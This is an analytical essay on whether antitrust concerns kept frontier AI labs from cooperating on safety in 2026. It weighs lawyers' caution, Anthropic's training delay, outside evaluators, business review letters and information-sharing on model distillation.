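The best-known evidence that worry about antitrust affects daily work is the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 warning about cautious in-house lawyers, which Just Security quotes. The institute made an informed prediction based on the lawyers' incentives and did not document advice that any particular lawyer gave.

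Company lawyers have an incentive to be cautious, because they get little credit if an exchange they approve prevents an accident but may be blamed if it leads to a lawsuit. The available legal arguments can also be weak. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the same institute, proposes that a professional body comparable to the American Bar Association adopt ethical standards forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is a "colorable argument" for judging such standards under the rule of reason, not that they would survive that test. One of its conditions is that the standards must not directly affect output, but a court might well find that a ban on building certain models does. A company lawyer would want a stronger argument before approving a pause.

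*Just Security* describes another way the law could discourage contact, even if no lawyer refuses permission. Antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts and takes time, so busy researchers may not bother to ask a lawyer. The process may be even harder for a startup with few lawyers. If this happens often, it would help explain why developers have reported so few abandoned projects, since they would have nothing to report when a researcher never raised an idea.

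The article also cites employees who, off the record, blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for stopping projects. They are well placed to know that a project stopped but may not know why. A manager who does not want to help a competitor can avoid an argument by telling staff that the legal department objected.

People who had advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill wrote the article, so they have a reason to emphasize accounts that support new legislation. But they concede, against their own case, that competitive pressures and personal rivalries may also limit how far the leading companies are willing to work together.

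The cybersecurity precedent makes the accounts more believable, because the agencies that found the same hesitation among companies in 2014 had no stake in an AI bill. AI companies' lawyers are probably not much bolder. Antitrust advice therefore probably slows informal contact between labs, but the accounts don't show how much the labs would have cooperated without it.

### Which steps needed an agreement?

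Neither OpenAI's pauses after the July incident nor Anthropic's postponed training run depended on an agreement. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Bringing in outside evaluators did not require an agreement either. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, which suggests that outside scrutiny had some value even without the full access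 Amodei had promised.

Antitrust would therefore have been a poor excuse for postponing any of these steps. Anthropic's change of position supports the critics. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that in June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger had called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. In November, Anthropic delayed its training run without that condition.

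But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk. A company with a lead of a few months can more easily accept a six-week delay than one that long. Anthropic's conduct shows that a developer can take a modest step alone, but not that it could survive a much longer delay.

Even the modest step may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. UA.News reports that the company continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to strengthen security for its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original November date. The blogger still accepts that the company probably postponed something, because its October share prospectus disclosed a delay of "more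 than a month", and a false statement there could bring legal liability.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but the share price is a poor measure of its cost. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index provider was adding it to its global indexes.

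Amodei's own theory of how safety practices spread offers some support for acting alone. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers reward it, and competitors copy the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. Competitors may lawfully copy a safety practice if each decides for itself.

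Delays are harder to spread by example than evaluators are, because a company gives up little by copying its rival's evaluators but gains time by ignoring its rival's delay. This may be why the companies kept returning to common limits. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, Ya Libnan reports. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. No company can impose a shared limit by itself, so the proposal would require a law or an agreement.

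### Did developers seek clearance?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it had asked for a business review letter on safety cooperation or accepted Stanley Woodward's offer of a meeting at the Department of Justice. This is only weak evidence that none did. The Department normally publishes a request together with its answer, so a pending request could remain unknown, and companies do not have to announce such meetings. AI companies also approached federal regulators about a broad exemption, and those regulators may have included the Department.

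Those approaches show that companies were willing to raise antitrust with the government, but they apparently wanted more than a letter. That was reasonable for a coordinated slowdown, because a letter would not have stopped customers from suing.

The lack of a known request is harder to excuse for exchanges of safety information. The FMF could have asked the Department whether adding adversarial distillation to its existing agreement would create an antitrust problem. ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, recommended this procedure in an article about the group of companies using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defense. It noted that the most common requests concern joint ventures or sharing business information.

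The procedure is slow, but distillation was a continuing problem. Three developers publicized it in February, and Meserole was still describing the legal uncertainty in June. A request in February might not have produced an answer by June, but it would have shown that the members were trying to settle the question.

The companies may have feared an unhelpful answer, or thought that a letter offered too little protection to justify the effort. They may also have avoided asking out of self-interest, because a favorable letter would have shown that existing law allowed the exchange and so weakened the case for an exemption. No public evidence shows that any developer reasoned this way, but a company hoping for broad relief from Congress would have had little incentive to show that a letter was enough.

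OpenAI did not announce a request for a waiver, which is consistent with its public position that its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one. It evidently did not think it had to wait for official approval. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the companies had also begun work on an industry standards body, and that Altman told employees they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

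Anthropic took part in these talks even though Amodei wanted a waiver for certain conversations. The subject of the talks may explain this. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

### Did companies hold back when cooperation would have paid?

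The best evidence that the antitrust worry was sincere comes from distillation, where holding back seems to have worked against the companies' own interests. Distillation can produce a cheap copy that takes customers from the developer of the original. Yet Meserole said that antitrust concerns had kept the FMF's members from discussing how to counter it. If antitrust were only an excuse for not helping competitors, the companies should have stopped citing it when cooperation would earn them money.

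The evidence is not conclusive, because the members' interests were not identical. Suppose Lab A is better than Lab B at detecting copiers. If Lab A keeps its methods secret, the copiers may move to Lab B, and Lab A's models become harder to copy than Lab B's. If it shares the methods, both labs are safer but Lab A loses that advantage. Lab A may also want to keep information about its customers from Lab B. A company could have commercial reasons to stay silent even though the industry as a whole would gain from cooperation.

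The industry also had a reason to stress this example in Congress. Lawmakers are more likely to relax antitrust law to stop Chinese companies from copying American models than to let American companies slow down together. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the Schiff–Banks proposal to an annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable. But Meserole asked for clearer guidance, not an exemption, so he is less likely to have exaggerated the problem to win broad legal relief.

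Antitrust did not prevent all cooperation on distillation, since some members were reportedly sharing information to detect it. They did not discuss joint countermeasures, which carried greater legal risk. Companies cautious about antitrust would behave this way, but companies protecting their trade secrets might do the same.

The cartel critics' argument is also some evidence that antitrust law was a real deterrent. If loss-making developers would profit from a joint slowdown, as The American Conservative argues, they had a strong motive to agree on one. Yet they had apparently announced no joint limit on training or releases by early December. Fear of antitrust liability is one plausible explanation. Another is that the companies did not trust one another to keep such an agreement, in which case an exemption alone would not have produced a slowdown.
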